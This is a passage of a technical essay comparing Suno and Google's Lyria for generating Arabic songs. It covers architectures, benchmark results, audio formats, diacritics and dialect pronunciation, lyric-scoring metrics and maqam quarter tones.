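The best test would be to train both designs on the same music. Tal, Kreuk and Adi (2025) did this in *Auto-Regressive vs Flow-Matching*, using about 20,000 hours of recordings and networks of about 400 million parameters. Instead of ordinary diffusion, they used flow matching, a closely related method. It mixes noise e and latents z₀ along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)e + tz₀, and trains the network to predict the direction from noise to music, z₀ − e.

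The main comparison used EnCodec for both designs. The token model predicted EnCodec's codes, and the flow model generated the continuous numbers that EnCodec rounds to get those codes. Another flow model was trained on latents from a separate autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without the rounding). The table shows the Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how far a set of generated clips is from real recordings, so lower is better.

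| Frames per second | Token model | Flow matching, EnCodec | Flow matching, separate autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

With the same codec, the token model was ahead of the flow-matching model by at most 0.04. Going from 25 to 100 frames a second made the token model worse by 0.24, so the frame rate mattered far more than the choice between tokens and flow matching. The larger gap in the last column is hard to interpret, because Tal and colleagues had adapted the separate autoencoder to match the others and warned that it might not be at its best. With EnCodec, an automatic score for production quality was slightly higher for flow matching at 25 and 50 frames a second and for the token model at 100. These results don't suggest that diffusion-like models are generally cleaner.

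When the prompt included a chord progression, the token model followed it more closely, overlapping with the requested chords by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.33 for flow matching. Flow matching was better at filling gaps in a recording. People rated how smoothly each model filled a five-second gap, and a flow model trained for the task scored 8.11 out of 10, against 7.57 for the token model. Flow matching was also faster in most conditions, although cutting it to ten steps badly degraded the sound.

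These results are weak evidence about full songs, because the clips in the main comparison lasted ten seconds, too short for a verse and chorus, and the prompts contained no lyrics. The Fréchet Audio Distance also correlates only weakly with what people prefer in music, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues.

*DiffRhythm* (2025) is closer to the Arabic comparison because it tested complete song generators with vocals. Its latent diffusion model beat SongLM, a token model, on sound quality and made 18.2% fewer errors in the speech sounds of the lyrics, but SongLM scored slightly higher on musicality. The diffusion model was also about 50 times faster, generating a song of four minutes and 45 seconds in about 11 seconds.

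That pattern looks like Shulman's cartoon and is probably the best published support for Alanbatnews' explanation. But the test compared two finished systems that differ in much more than the choice between tokens and diffusion, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The diffusion system also produced clearer words, which would favor Lyria for anyone trying to follow Arabic lyrics.

Diffusion models can generate more than short clips. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pure diffusion model that produces the voice and the accompaniment as separate tracks, and Modrzejewski and colleagues list its maximum length as five minutes. Google says its own Lyria 3 Pro makes tracks of about three minutes, and the Lyria 3 model card also covers later versions. The 30-second limit in February was therefore more likely a product decision than a consequence of the design.

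Token models can also produce audio in professional formats. HeartMuLa, an open token model from 2026, generates up to six minutes of 48 kHz stereo, so token models are not limited to the low sample rates of MusicGen and MusicLM.

Token models can also improve detail without diffusion. *LeVo* (2025) uses two transformers. The larger one predicts tokens that encode the melody, rhythm and tempo of the whole mix. The smaller one uses that output to predict separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment, which add finer acoustic detail.

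Many recent systems combine the approaches. *SongBloom* sketches a passage with an autoregressive model and refines it with diffusion before sketching the next. *DiffRhythm 2* generates latents in blocks, each depending on the ones before it, so it works from left to right without discrete tokens. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a language model to write a melody and semantic tokens, and a diffusion model to produce the sound. In its developers' own blind tests with experts, it matched the strongest closed commercial systems.

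This division of labor gives Alanbatnews' explanation some indirect support, since developers probably wouldn't use a language model for the plan and a diffusion model for the sound unless they saw an advantage in each. But combining them can make the sound worse, because the diffusion model is trained on accurate plans of real songs and then has to generate new songs from the language model's imperfect plans. WanSong's developers avoided this problem by leaving out the planner.

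If Suno's Arabic singing really is more expressive than Lyria's, training on listeners' preferences is at least as plausible a cause as token prediction. Modrzejewski and colleagues examined 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026, and 11 of them, including both token and diffusion models, had an additional training stage based on preferences. Suno has an especially large supply of such data, drawn from millions of choices by its users. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that a "tremendous amount" of the company's advantage came from studying what its users prefer and training its models on it.

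## Singing voices and sound quality

Alanbatnews credits Suno with emotion and Lyria with clarity, and both judgments could be true of the same pair of songs. A recording can be free of noise while its singer sounds like a machine, and people still listen to scratchy old records of Umm Kulthum because the performances are great despite the poor sound.

### Fidelity, naturalness and expression

Technical fidelity is the quality of the audio itself, which is reduced by hiss, distortion, missing high frequencies and smeared instruments. Naturalness is how much the voice sounds like a person's. *MPEcho* (2026), a paper on generating cover songs, lists the usual failures as a robotic tone, mispronounced lyrics and unnatural prosody (the rhythm and stress of the words). Expression is how the singer performs the song, for example with restraint in the verse and more intensity in the chorus.

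Researchers often ask listeners to rate different qualities of a singing voice separately. For *VITA-QinYu* (2026), which describes a speech model that can also sing, three annotators scored responses to 100 singing requests on sound quality, clarity of pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness. *Synthetic Singers* (2026), a review of singing synthesis, groups naturalness and expressiveness together. This makes some sense, since a voice that never changes in loudness sounds both lifeless and artificial. But a convincingly human voice can still sing a lament without emotion, so this section treats the two separately.

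A gap like the one between Suno and Lyria could arise without any difference between tokens and diffusion. In tests for the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), in-house music experts compared songs that one generator made with different kinds of audio tokens. Several codebooks gave good fidelity but weak musicality, while a single codebook gave good musicality with slightly lower fidelity. Both versions predicted tokens. However, the developers published no scores for this comparison, and musicality is a broader idea than expressive singing.

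Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report figures for Suno in *LeVo 2*. They asked 20 music professionals to rate 100 Chinese and 100 English songs from each system on a scale from 1 to 10, and used speech recognition software to count errors in the sung words. The table shows the three commercial systems and LeVo 2, the team's own generator.

| | Vocal sound | Accompaniment sound | Overall musicality | Errors in speech sounds |
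|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 6.77 | 7.10 | 5.72 | 12.4% |
| Mureka v8 | 6.72 | 7.11 | 5.69 | 10.0% |
| LeVo 2 | 6.53 | 7.10 | 5.48 | 8.6% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 6.49 | 6.83 | 5.22 | 7.8% |

Suno had the best voice of the four but the least accurate words, while MiniMax had the most accurate words and the worst voice. Part of this may be due to the transcription software, because a singer who stretches a vowel for effect is harder to transcribe. But the trade-off also appeared when Lei and colleagues trained an earlier stage of LeVo 2 only to get the lyrics right. Errors fell from 10.6% to 9.0%, while the score for vocal sound fell from 6.17 to 5.86 and overall musicality from 5.02 to 4.77.

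### What 44.1 kHz guarantees

The sample rate limits the highest frequency the file can hold. Capturing a tone takes more than two samples per cycle, so a 44.1 kHz file can hold frequencies up to 22.05 kHz. That is enough for listening because human hearing stops at about 20 kHz. But 44.1 kHz is only the ordinary CD rate, which Fender's *Mixing Down*, a manual page for recording software, pairs with 16-bit samples.

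An audio file can have a high sample rate without containing high frequencies. For *MUSEBENCH*, a collection of tracks for testing AI music detectors, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) generated some tracks at 32 kHz and then converted them to 48 kHz. The generator could produce nothing above 16 kHz, and conversion does not add the missing frequencies. To catch such files, StepAudio's developers check the spectrum of their training recordings for signs of conversion.

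A higher sample rate does not always preserve more of a recording. Amazon streams its standard music tier at 48 kHz and its lossless HD tier at 44.1 kHz, but the standard tier keeps less of the recording because its lossy compression discards part of the sound.

Alanbatnews also says Lyria excels in bit depth, the number of bits that store each sample. Bit depth determines how quiet a detail can be before it is lost in rounding noise. Each bit adds about 6 decibels of range, so 16 bits give about 96 decibels. Google's documentation doesn't list a bit depth for Lyria 3. The model usually outputs MP3s, which have no fixed bit depth because they store frequency components instead of samples.

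MP3 is lossy as well. Uncompressed CD audio uses 44,100 × 16 × 2 = 1,411,200 bits a second, and an MP3 at the highest standard rate, 320,000 bits a second, uses less than a quarter of that. Many listeners will never notice the difference, but studios care because they process the sound further. *What should my submitted file look like?*, from the London recording studio Abbey Road, asks for WAV or AIFF files (both normally uncompressed) at 44.1 to 96 kHz. A Lyria 3 track would meet the minimum sample rate but be in the wrong format. *File format for resources*, from Google's own YouTube, asks record labels for lossless or uncompressed files, accepts 320 kbps MP3 as a fallback, and warns that compressed files may sound worse after YouTube converts them.

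The companies document the following formats:

| | File types | Stated sample rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Clip | MP3 | 44.1 kHz |
| Lyria 3 Pro | MP3 | 44.1 or 48 kHz, depending on the page |
| Lyria 3.5 | MP3, or WAV on request | 44.1 kHz |
| Suno, free plan | MP3 | None |
| Suno, Pro and Premier | MP3, or WAV from the website | None |

Google's *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* lists 48 kHz stereo for Lyria 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's Lyria 3 developer guide gives 44.1 kHz for both the Pro and Clip models. The 48 kHz page also lists the Clip model's code where the Pro model's should be, so the guide is probably a little more reliable. Opening a downloaded track in an audio editor would show the actual sample rate, though no listener could hear the extra frequency range at 48 kHz.

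Suno's help pages are less specific about audio quality. *Why can't I download wav files?* describes the free download as a "lightweight mp3" and says only subscribers can download WAV files. *Exporting from Studio* says Suno's editing software exports "high-quality WAV files" but doesn't give a sample rate or bit depth.

On file formats alone, a paying Suno user therefore has the more professional product, contrary to what Alanbatnews implies. The advantage is limited because saving a song as a WAV file doesn't improve a bad vocal.

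No audio format removes the model's own errors. The decoder can leave regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum as it builds the waveform. Liu and colleagues found such traces in their collection, which includes music from Suno and Lyria RealTime, Google's model for live performance, but not Lyria 3. The streaming service Deezer uses these peaks to detect AI music, though they may be too faint to bother a listener.

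### Voices that blur into the instruments

Alanbatnews reports that instruments run into the voice in Suno's songs, a fault with a plausible technical cause. Some generators encode the whole mix as a single stream of tokens. If the voice could make any of 100 sounds at one moment and the band any of 100, one table covering every combination would need 10,000 entries, while two separate tables would need 100 each. If the shared table is too small, the codec has to approximate. A loud drum can also mask a quiet consonant, so the tokens describe the drum well but the consonant badly.

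Lei and colleagues identify both problems in systems with mixed tokens. Predicting voice and accompaniment separately gives cleaner parts, but they may drift out of harmony. LeVo 2, like the original LeVo, plans the mix first and then refines the two parts. Adding the refinement stage raised the vocal sound score from 6.32 to 6.53 and the accompaniment sound score from 6.91 to 7.10.

Suno has not published its token design, so it is unknown whether it has this problem for this reason. Lyria 3 could have the same problem, since a continuous latent can also describe a muddled mixture and Google has not said that the model generates the voice separately. RoEx's *How to Mix and Master Suno Stems* also reports that Suno's vocals often blend into the rest of the audio, but RoEx sells mixing software and has an interest in finding something to fix.

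Blurring matters most to someone who wants to remix the song. Each sample of a mix is the sum of the voice and the accompaniment, so a value of 7 could be 5 + 2 or 3 + 4. Separation software estimates the split from patterns in its training data. It is less accurate when an oud and a singer share a note, because many of their overtones fall on the same frequencies. Sound On Sound, a recording magazine, notes that even well-trained software sometimes confuses the harmonics of two instruments. The split has a correct answer for a human recording, because somebody sang the vocal, but a generator that produces only a mix may never have made a separate vocal.

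Suno rebuilt its stem extraction in June 2026. Suno's *We’ve made improvements to Stem Separation* (2026) explains that cutting up a finished mix can leave "bleed between parts" and "watery artifacts". Suno now has its latest model listen to the song and generate each stem afresh. Suno's *Advanced Stem Separation* describes three ways to do this:

- Auto Split divides a song into up to 12 stems for 50 credits, though it sometimes labels them wrongly.
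- Split from Mix extracts one voice or instrument and also returns everything else as a second track, for 20 credits in total.
- Advanced Split offers nearly 100 instruments to choose from, and only Premier subscribers can use it.

Requesting an instrument that isn't in the song may still use credits and produce nothing usable. Suno lets users download stems as MP3, WAV or MIDI files (MIDI stores notes instead of sound).

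Regeneration should give cleaner stems, but each one is a new rendering of the part, so a regenerated vocal might change a syllable or drop an ornament that the user liked. According to Sound On Sound, stems from ordinary separation often add up to exactly the original file. Suno doesn't promise this. Its clean stems also can't show whether the original mix was blurred, so anyone testing that complaint should use another company's separation software.

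### Google's evaluation of Lyria 3

Google tested Lyria 3 on most of the right qualities. Google DeepMind says it used human and automated judgments to evaluate music quality and aesthetics, vocal quality, audio fidelity and prompt adherence (how closely a track follows the request). Music experts helped design a framework with a wide range of prompts that tested genres, moods and instruments, including combinations unlike the training data. Google compared several music generators but names only Lyria 2.

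Apart from the gain in fidelity over Lyria 2, Google DeepMind reports only that Lyria 3 follows instructions better when a song has lyrics. It gives no results for vocal quality or aesthetics, and no comparison with Suno. Companies usually publish clear wins, but model cards are short, so the omission proves little. The gain in fidelity is consistent with Alanbatnews' praise for Lyria's clarity, but Lyria 3 could be a large improvement on Lyria 2 and still be worse than Suno.

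Google's advertising was less reserved, promising developers "realistic vocals that convey expressive nuance" in March 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*, Google promised more realistic and emotional vocals and better pronunciation when it launched Lyria 3.5 on 29 July. Alanbatnews preferred Suno in these areas, and Google evidently thought Lyria 3 could improve in them.

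### Hands-on reviews and independent tests

Early reviewers of Lyria 3 complained more about performance than about noise. For Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini's Lyria 3*, Elton Jones first asked for a grumbling hip-hop song about a New York snowstorm. Jones found the beat decent but cringed at the rapper, who sounded like a Will Smith fan in a school talent show. The second song was celebratory rock, based on a photo of Jones with the wrestler Jake "The Snake" Roberts. Jones liked it enough to replay it, despite its corny lyrics. Jones found the third, a house track with a male and a female singer, respectable but generic.

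In *How does Google's Lyria 3 music generator work?*, written for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Amante gave Lyria 3 harder tasks. The first was a Gregorian chant over an electronic beat in 7/8, an uneven seven-beat rhythm. Lyria 3 kept the rhythm accurately, but Amante heard a "clinical coldness", and the choir sounded contrived because its voices did not blend. In a piece for harpsichord and metal guitar, the guitar drowned out the harpsichord. The last task was very fast jazz turning into electronic music, for which Lyria 3 produced "frozen" swing and almost no electronic section.

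The chant was very precise but had little expression, which fits Alanbatnews' verdict. The harpsichord piece is evidence against that verdict, because one part obscured another, and Alanbatnews found a similar fault only in Suno. Metal guitars can also drown out a harpsichord in a mix made by a person. Neither reviewer ran the same prompts through Suno or reported on a song in Arabic.

Independent tests have not filled the gap. In *TTM-Bench*, Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues (2026) generated 26,000 half-minute tracks with 13 systems, including Lyria 3, but they left out Suno and used software to remove any vocals before scoring. The scores measured how well the music matched the requested style, tempo and timbre, not the singing.

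*SongBench* (2026) covers Suno but not Lyria. Wu, Lei and colleagues trained an automatic judge on expert ratings of 11,717 Chinese and English songs, with separate scores for seven qualities. Suno v4.5 scored 6.94 out of 10 for vocals, its best result, and 6.56 for mixing, its second worst. Alanbatnews similarly described an expressive singer in a blurred mix. The pattern may not be specific to Suno, since Mureka O2, another commercial generator, also had it. Suno v5 scored higher, with 7.28 for vocals and 6.96 for mixing, so a tester on Suno's free plan, which used a v4.5 model, may have heard more blurring than a subscriber would have.

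Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a ranking based on blind votes, includes newer models from both companies, but its voters choose between whole tracks, so a track with weak singing could win because of its instrumental backing.

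## Arabic lyrics: vowels, consonants and dialects

A music generator can have a clear, expressive voice and still sing the wrong words. Alanbatnews does not report whether either system pronounced its Arabic correctly, and it never mentions vowels or dialect. The omission matters because Arabic text gives a singer much less information about pronunciation than Spanish or Italian text does.

### From written letters to sung syllables

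Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels. The letters كتب (k-t-b) can stand for *kataba* (he wrote), *kutiba* (it was written) or *kutub* (books). *Kataba* and *kutiba* have three syllables and *kutub* has two, so a wrong guess can change the rhythm as well as the meaning.

Readers normally work out the vowels from context. Where a mistake would matter, as in the Quran or a children's book, writers add diacritics, optional marks above or below the letters. A *fatḥa* adds a short *a*, a *kasra* a short *i* and a *ḍamma* a short *u*. A *sukūn* shows that no vowel follows, and a *shadda* doubles the consonant.

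The invented line سألت القمر عن قلبي shows how much vowel marks affect how a line is read. In the table, ʾ is a glottal stop (the catch in the middle of "uh-oh"), ʿ is a consonant made deep in the throat, and a bar over a vowel means it is long.

| Marked text | Meaning | Sung syllables | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| سَأَلْتُ القَمَرَ عَنْ قَلْبِي | I asked the moon about my heart | sa-ʾal-tul-qa-ma-ra-ʿan-qal-bī | 9 |
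| سَأَلَتِ القَمَرَ عَنْ قَلْبِي | She asked the moon about my heart | sa-ʾa-la-til-qa-ma-ra-ʿan-qal-bī | 10 |

Without marks, the two lines look identical. The first word could also be *saʾalta* or *saʾalti*, "you asked" said to a man or a woman. A *ḍamma* on its last letter is enough to show that it means "I asked". The singer then has to join the words. The *a* of *al-* (the) disappears after a vowel, so *saʾaltu al-qamara* becomes *sa-ʾal-tul-qa-ma-ra*.

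If the melody has nine notes, the "she" reading has one syllable too many, so the singer must fit two syllables onto one note. Suno and Lyria normally generate their own melodies, so an extra note can hide this mistake in the first verse. The mistake is more likely to show in the second verse, when new words have to fit the same tune.

Google's notice of the Arabic beta contains no advice on diacritics. A user can check whether a generator follows them by entering the line once with each set of marks. If it sings "I asked" both times, it is probably ignoring the marks. Marking only the ambiguous words may be safest, since Arabic lyrics online rarely have full diacritics and a fully marked text may differ from the text the model was trained on.

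### Sounds that blur in singing

Arabic has pairs of plain and emphatic consonants. To pronounce an emphatic consonant, the speaker draws the back of the tongue towards the throat, which also darkens nearby vowels. For example, *sayf*, with a plain س, means "sword", and *ṣayf*, with an emphatic ص, means "summer".

Listeners tell the two apart partly by the darker vowel, and vowels are harder to distinguish on high notes. A sung note contains frequencies only at multiples of its pitch. At 600 Hz, these are 600, 1,200, 1,800 and so on, which are too far apart to show the vowel's exact quality. Trained singers also deliberately alter their vowels to make high notes easier to sing.

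Singing can also obscure the difference between long and short vowels. *Jamal* (جمل) means "camel" and *jamāl* (جمال) means "beauty". Arabic spelling shows the long vowel, but a singer who holds the second syllable of *jamal* for two beats has more or less sung "beauty". Human singers do this routinely and listeners rely on context, so a tester should not count every stretched vowel as an AI error. Pronouncing the *q* of *qalbī* ("my heart") as a *k* is harder to excuse in formal Arabic, because *kalbī* means "my dog".

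### One spelling, several dialects

Most popular songs are in regional dialects rather than formal Arabic. The letter ق is pronounced *q* in formal Arabic, as a glottal stop in Cairo and usually as *g* in the Gulf, so the same spelling of "my heart" can be read as *qalbī*, *ʾalbi* or *galbi*. A Cairo singer would also drop the formal endings from the invented line and sing *sa-ʾal-til-ʾa-mar-ʿan-ʾal-bi*, which has eight syllables instead of nine.

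*Tarab* (El-Haj, 2026) compiles the lyrics of 34,239 Arabic songs and a large collection of poetry. Egyptian and Gulf Arabic each account for about 26% of the song lines and Levantine Arabic for 21%, and "my heart" is among the common words in several dialects. The corpus can't show how many songs are in formal Arabic, because the six dialect totals add up to exactly the number of song lines, which means every song has a regional label. Umm Kulthum sang some famous poems in formal Arabic, and the corpus would presumably count those as Egyptian, so the labels may follow the singer's origin more than the words.

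Diacritics do not solve the dialect problem. *SHAMS* (Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully marked ق can still be a glottal stop, a *k* or a *g*, depending on the speaker. A simple substitution rule would also fail, because people mix formal and everyday words. In one of the paper's recordings, a Syrian speaker uses, in the same sentence, a glottal stop in the word for "market" and a *q* in the word for "economy".

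Sapirstein and colleagues also asked AI systems to turn unmarked Levantine text into phonetic spelling. All of them had trouble with rural Palestinian speech, where ق is pronounced *k*, and used the formal *q* or the urban glottal stop instead. A music generator may make similar errors, such as singing a village wedding song in a city accent. Naming the dialect in the prompt or respelling words might help. Iraqis, for instance, sometimes write گلبي, using a Persian letter for *g*.

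### Research on diacritics and synthetic speech

Software can add diacritics for users who don't want to do it by hand, but the result needs checking. Sapirstein and colleagues tested seven systems on 1,300 short recordings from five Levantine varieties, scoring them against reference marks that matched what the speakers said. Levanti, a tool made for Levantine Arabic, had an error rate of 7.8%, though it had drafted some of the reference marks. The rate was 11.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 15.0% for GPT 5.5 and 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Three tools for formal Arabic had rates between 24% and 27%, largely because they added formal endings that Levantine speakers drop.

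At Gemini's error rate, a Levantine line as long as the invented one (15 letters) would average between one and two errors. Some of these would be debatable, since two native speakers who marked the same recordings agreed on only 93.2% of the letters.

Research on synthetic Arabic voices is mostly about speech, not singing. *More Data, Fewer Diacritics* (Musleh, Zhang and Darwish, 2026) provides the best evidence on diacritics. The researchers trained the same speech model with and without diacritics on up to 4,000 hours of recordings, then used speech recognition software to count how many words came out wrong. The 100-hour row is for their more varied set of speakers.

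| Training data | With diacritics | Without diacritics |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 3.48% | 4.06% |
| 1,000 hours | 2.55% | 3.12% |
| 4,000 hours | 1.67% | 3.18% |

In Musleh and colleagues' results, the gap between the versions with and without diacritics was largest at 4,000 hours of data, where diacritics nearly halved the errors. They conclude that more data narrows the gap, but their figures support only a weaker claim, that a model with 1,000 hours and no diacritics can beat one with 100 hours and diacritics. *ArVoice* (2025), which describes a dataset of formal Arabic speech, also found an advantage for text with diacritics.

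Speech models can work without diacritics, though. *Habibi* (2026) describes a system that covers more than 12 regional dialects from unmarked text. It trains on formal Arabic first, then on dialects. In *Fanar 2.0* (2026), three systems that generate Arabic speech had error rates of only 1.4% to 1.6%.

Those low figures do not apply to songs. A speech model can give each syllable its natural length, but a singing model has to fit syllables to notes and keep the words clear over the instruments.

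### How researchers score sung words

Researchers usually check lyrics with a speech recogniser, software that writes down what it hears. They compare its transcript with the intended words and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words replaced by others, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of words in the original lyrics. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%. The phoneme error rate uses the same formula for individual speech sounds. It penalizes small mistakes less, since one wrong consonant counts as one wrong sound rather than a whole wrong word.

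Both measures can miss the most typical Arabic mistake. If a generator sings "she asked" instead of "I asked" in the invented line, it adds one vowel and changes another. The intended line has 22 speech sounds, so the phoneme error rate should be 2/22, or about 9%. But a recogniser would write سألت for either version, so the word error rate would be zero.

The phoneme error rate could be zero as well. *Muse* (2026), a paper on a song generator, describes transcribing the singing as ordinary text and then converting both the transcript and the lyrics into speech sounds. In Arabic, the transcript would already have lost the wrong vowel. Even a recogniser that wrote diacritics might not help, because researchers often delete them before scoring, as in *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), a study of Saudi and Gulf speech. For the same reason, the table from Musleh and colleagues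 may understate the value of diacritics.

A recogniser can also report errors that the singer never made:

- **It mishears singing.** In *Lyrics Transcription for Humans* (2024), OpenAI's Whisper got about 38% of the words wrong in songs. More recent recognisers may do better, but *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) still found a version of Whisper adapted to Greek songs hearing "hand" as "old men". It also dropped short words in fast passages.
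- **It depends on how researchers prepare the audio.** Removing the accompaniment makes the words easier to recognise, but *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) found that the separation software leaves traces that make Whisper skip some vocals.
- **It rewrites dialect as formal Arabic.** Sapirstein and colleagues give the example of a Lebanese speaker saying that a school was very good. A recogniser designed for formal Arabic kept the meaning but replaced most of the words.
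- **It spells a correct word differently.** *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, notes that the dialects have no standard spelling. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, merged common spelling variants in Sudanese Arabic and lowered the word error rate by 5 to 13 points without changing the recognisers at all.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *Sada-ASR* (2026), an Arabic speech recogniser got more Lebanese words wrong than Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 (25.0% against 23.1%) but fewer letters (10.9% against 11.8%). The recogniser tended to write Lebanese words in their formal spelling, which often changes only one letter but makes the whole word count as wrong.

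Speech recognisers make many errors on Arabic dialects even when the words are spoken rather than sung. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 recognisers, and the best got 10% of words wrong in formal Arabic but about 46% in Emirati and Palestinian speech. In the main Iraqi dialect, every recogniser got at least 71% of words wrong. In *Almieyar* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe got only 28% of Iraqi words wrong. The recordings and systems differ, but the results vary so widely that a single figure for "accuracy in Arabic" is of little use.

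Recognisers can also miss pronunciation errors. They use context to guess unclear words, so they may transcribe a mumbled *qalbī* as a correct قلبي. Transcribing speech sounds directly would avoid some of this, but when Sapirstein and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on that task with Levantine speech, its error rate was 20.5%, which is too high to compare two singing models reliably.

Native speakers remain the best judges of Arabic songs. *YuE* (2025), a paper on an open song generator, gives useful criteria for human raters, such as whether the singer performs the given lyrics, pronounces them clearly and fits them to the beat. For Arabic, raters should also write down the short vowels they hear. A line like سألت القمر is a good test because it still makes sense with the wrong vowels.

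### Lyric accuracy in other languages

*HeartMuLa* (2026) compared Suno with other song generators in five languages, but did not include Arabic or Lyria. The table gives phoneme error rates for the commercial systems and for HeartMuLa.

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 13% | 23% | 35% | 38% | 15% |
| Suno v4.5 | 14% | 24% | 29% | 40% | 31% |
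| MiniMax 2.0 | 13% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| Mureka V7.6 | 28% | 29% | 30% | 49% | 24% |
| Udio v1.5 | 25% | 50% | 37% | 57% | 37% |
| HeartMuLa | 9% | 12% | 20% | 16% | 13% |

Suno v5's error rate was almost three times as high in Korean as in English, so a model's accuracy in English lyrics is a poor guide to its accuracy in a less common language. Compared with v4.5, v5 made half as many errors in Spanish but more in Japanese. Free Suno users in February 2026, who had a v4.5 model, might therefore have heard better or worse Arabic than subscribers.

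HeartMuLa's developers say their system had the lowest phoneme error rate in every language, but MiniMax's was slightly lower in Spanish. They also tested with their own recogniser and had trained HeartMuLa to prefer songs with low phoneme error rates, which may have given it an advantage. In a blind test with nine listeners, Suno v4.5 scored higher than HeartMuLa on how well the words and music fit together (77 against 71 out of 100), despite having more phoneme errors in both languages tested, English and Chinese.

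Training on error rates cut HeartMuLa's English error rate, the measure it was trained to improve, from 10.1% to 6.8%. The same method could backfire in Arabic dialects. If a recogniser built for formal Arabic failed to recognise a correct Cairo *ʾalbi*, it would count the word as an error, and training would push the generator towards the formal *qalbī*.

### Suno's supposed store of Arabic songs

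Alanbatnews says Suno has a large database of Arabic songs. Taken literally, this is misleading, because a music generator does not need to look songs up after training. Suno plausibly trained on many Arabic songs, but it has not confirmed this.

In August 2024, Suno told a US federal court that it had trained on practically every music file of decent quality on the open internet, tens of millions of recordings in all. It did not break this down by language, but if only 1% of ten million recordings were Arabic, Suno would have had 100,000 Arabic songs, about three times as many as in El-Haj's corpus. But the statement predates v5, so it does not establish what that model was trained on.

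That many songs could be enough to learn the missing vowels. Musleh and colleagues note that the best software for adding diacritics is trained on more than five million words. Songs in El-Haj's corpus average about 204 words, so roughly 25,000 songs would contain five million. The lyrics would have to match the recordings, though, and large collections often have errors. Hamed found that in one widely used copy of a Sudanese speech dataset, only 85 of 3,547 recordings had the right transcript.

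Later disputes have not revealed how much Arabic music Suno trained on. *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July over works that its model had memorised. A user could run a similar check for Arabic by entering the words of a well-known song, describing only its general style, and listening for the original melody. A close match would be strong evidence that the song was in the training data, but a new melody would prove little, since models do not memorise most of what they learn from.

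Even a large Arabic collection would not by itself explain an advantage over Lyria 3. Google owns YouTube, which hosts an enormous amount of Arabic music, and has not disclosed how much of that music, if any, it used to train Lyria 3.

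## Quarter tones, maqam and Arabic instruments

A song can have perfectly pronounced words and still sound out of tune to Arabic listeners, because many traditional melodies use notes that a piano doesn't have. Alanbatnews gives no example of a quarter tone or rhythm that either system got wrong.

### Maqam Rast and its third note

Traditional Arabic melodies follow a maqam. Maqam World's *The Arabic Maqam* defines this as a system of scales, habitual phrases, ornaments and possible modulations (moves to another maqam). A maqam is built from fragments of three, four or five notes, each called a jins. Each jins has a tonic, where the melody comes to rest, and a second important note, the ghammaz, where a new jins often begins.

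Rast is one of the most common maqamat (the plural of maqam). The table shows its rising scale starting on middle C, using exact quarter tones of 50 cents. An octave has 1,200 cents, and neighbouring piano keys are 100 cents apart.

| Note | Cents above C | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 261.6 Hz |
| D | 200 | 293.7 Hz |
| E half-flat | 350 | 320.2 Hz |
| F | 500 | 349.2 Hz |
| G | 700 | 392.0 Hz |
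| A | 900 | 440.0 Hz |
| B half-flat | 1,050 | 479.8 Hz |
| C | 1,200 | 523.3 Hz |

A note *c* cents above middle C has a frequency of 261.6 × 2^(c/1200) Hz. The third note of Rast is 350 cents above middle C, so its frequency is about 320 Hz. The nearest piano keys are E flat at 311 Hz and E at 330 Hz. If a generator rounds both of Rast's half-flat notes up to the next key, the scale becomes C major.

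But musicians don't play exactly 350 cents. At a congress on Arabic music in Cairo in 1932, theorists tuned a qanun to 24 equal quarter tones. According to Abu Shumays (2009), in *The Fuzzy Boundaries of Intonation in Maqam*, every musician who tried it found it out of tune and retuned it. Abu Shumays, who plays in the Egyptian style, counts at least 12 different notes between the lowest E flat and the highest E, depending on the maqam. Syrian musicians tune the half-flat notes higher than Egyptians do.

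Ableton's *Rast 6*, a tuning preset for music software, offers four versions of Rast's third. The lowest is typical of later 20th-century Egypt and the highest of mid-20th-century Syria. Abu Shumays also developed these presets, so they are not independent confirmation. But Rabbaa, in *Modeling and Measuring of the Oriental Musical Scale*, also found that lute and violin players used higher pitches than equal quarter tones predict, and had to adjust the model by about 15 cents. Turkish theory puts the third of Rast at about 385 cents, closer to a piano's E than to the Egyptian note.

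A generator that sings the third at 340 or 365 cents could therefore be right, and 350 is only a convenient reference point.

Arabic music also depends on short melodic phrases, which Abu Shumays compares to words. Musicians learn these phrases by imitation and combine them into longer melodies. The same seven notes can sound like Arabic music, Mozart or Brahms, depending on the phrases. Some maqamat, such as Nahawand, have no half-flat notes, so an Arabic pop song without quarter tones may be correct.

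### How a generator could miss the note

Some music models can't produce the third of Rast because they generate notes rather than audio, using a vocabulary based on piano keys. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) acknowledges that a model trained on its 12-note vocabulary cannot express the quarter tones of Persian music or the finer divisions of Turkish makam.

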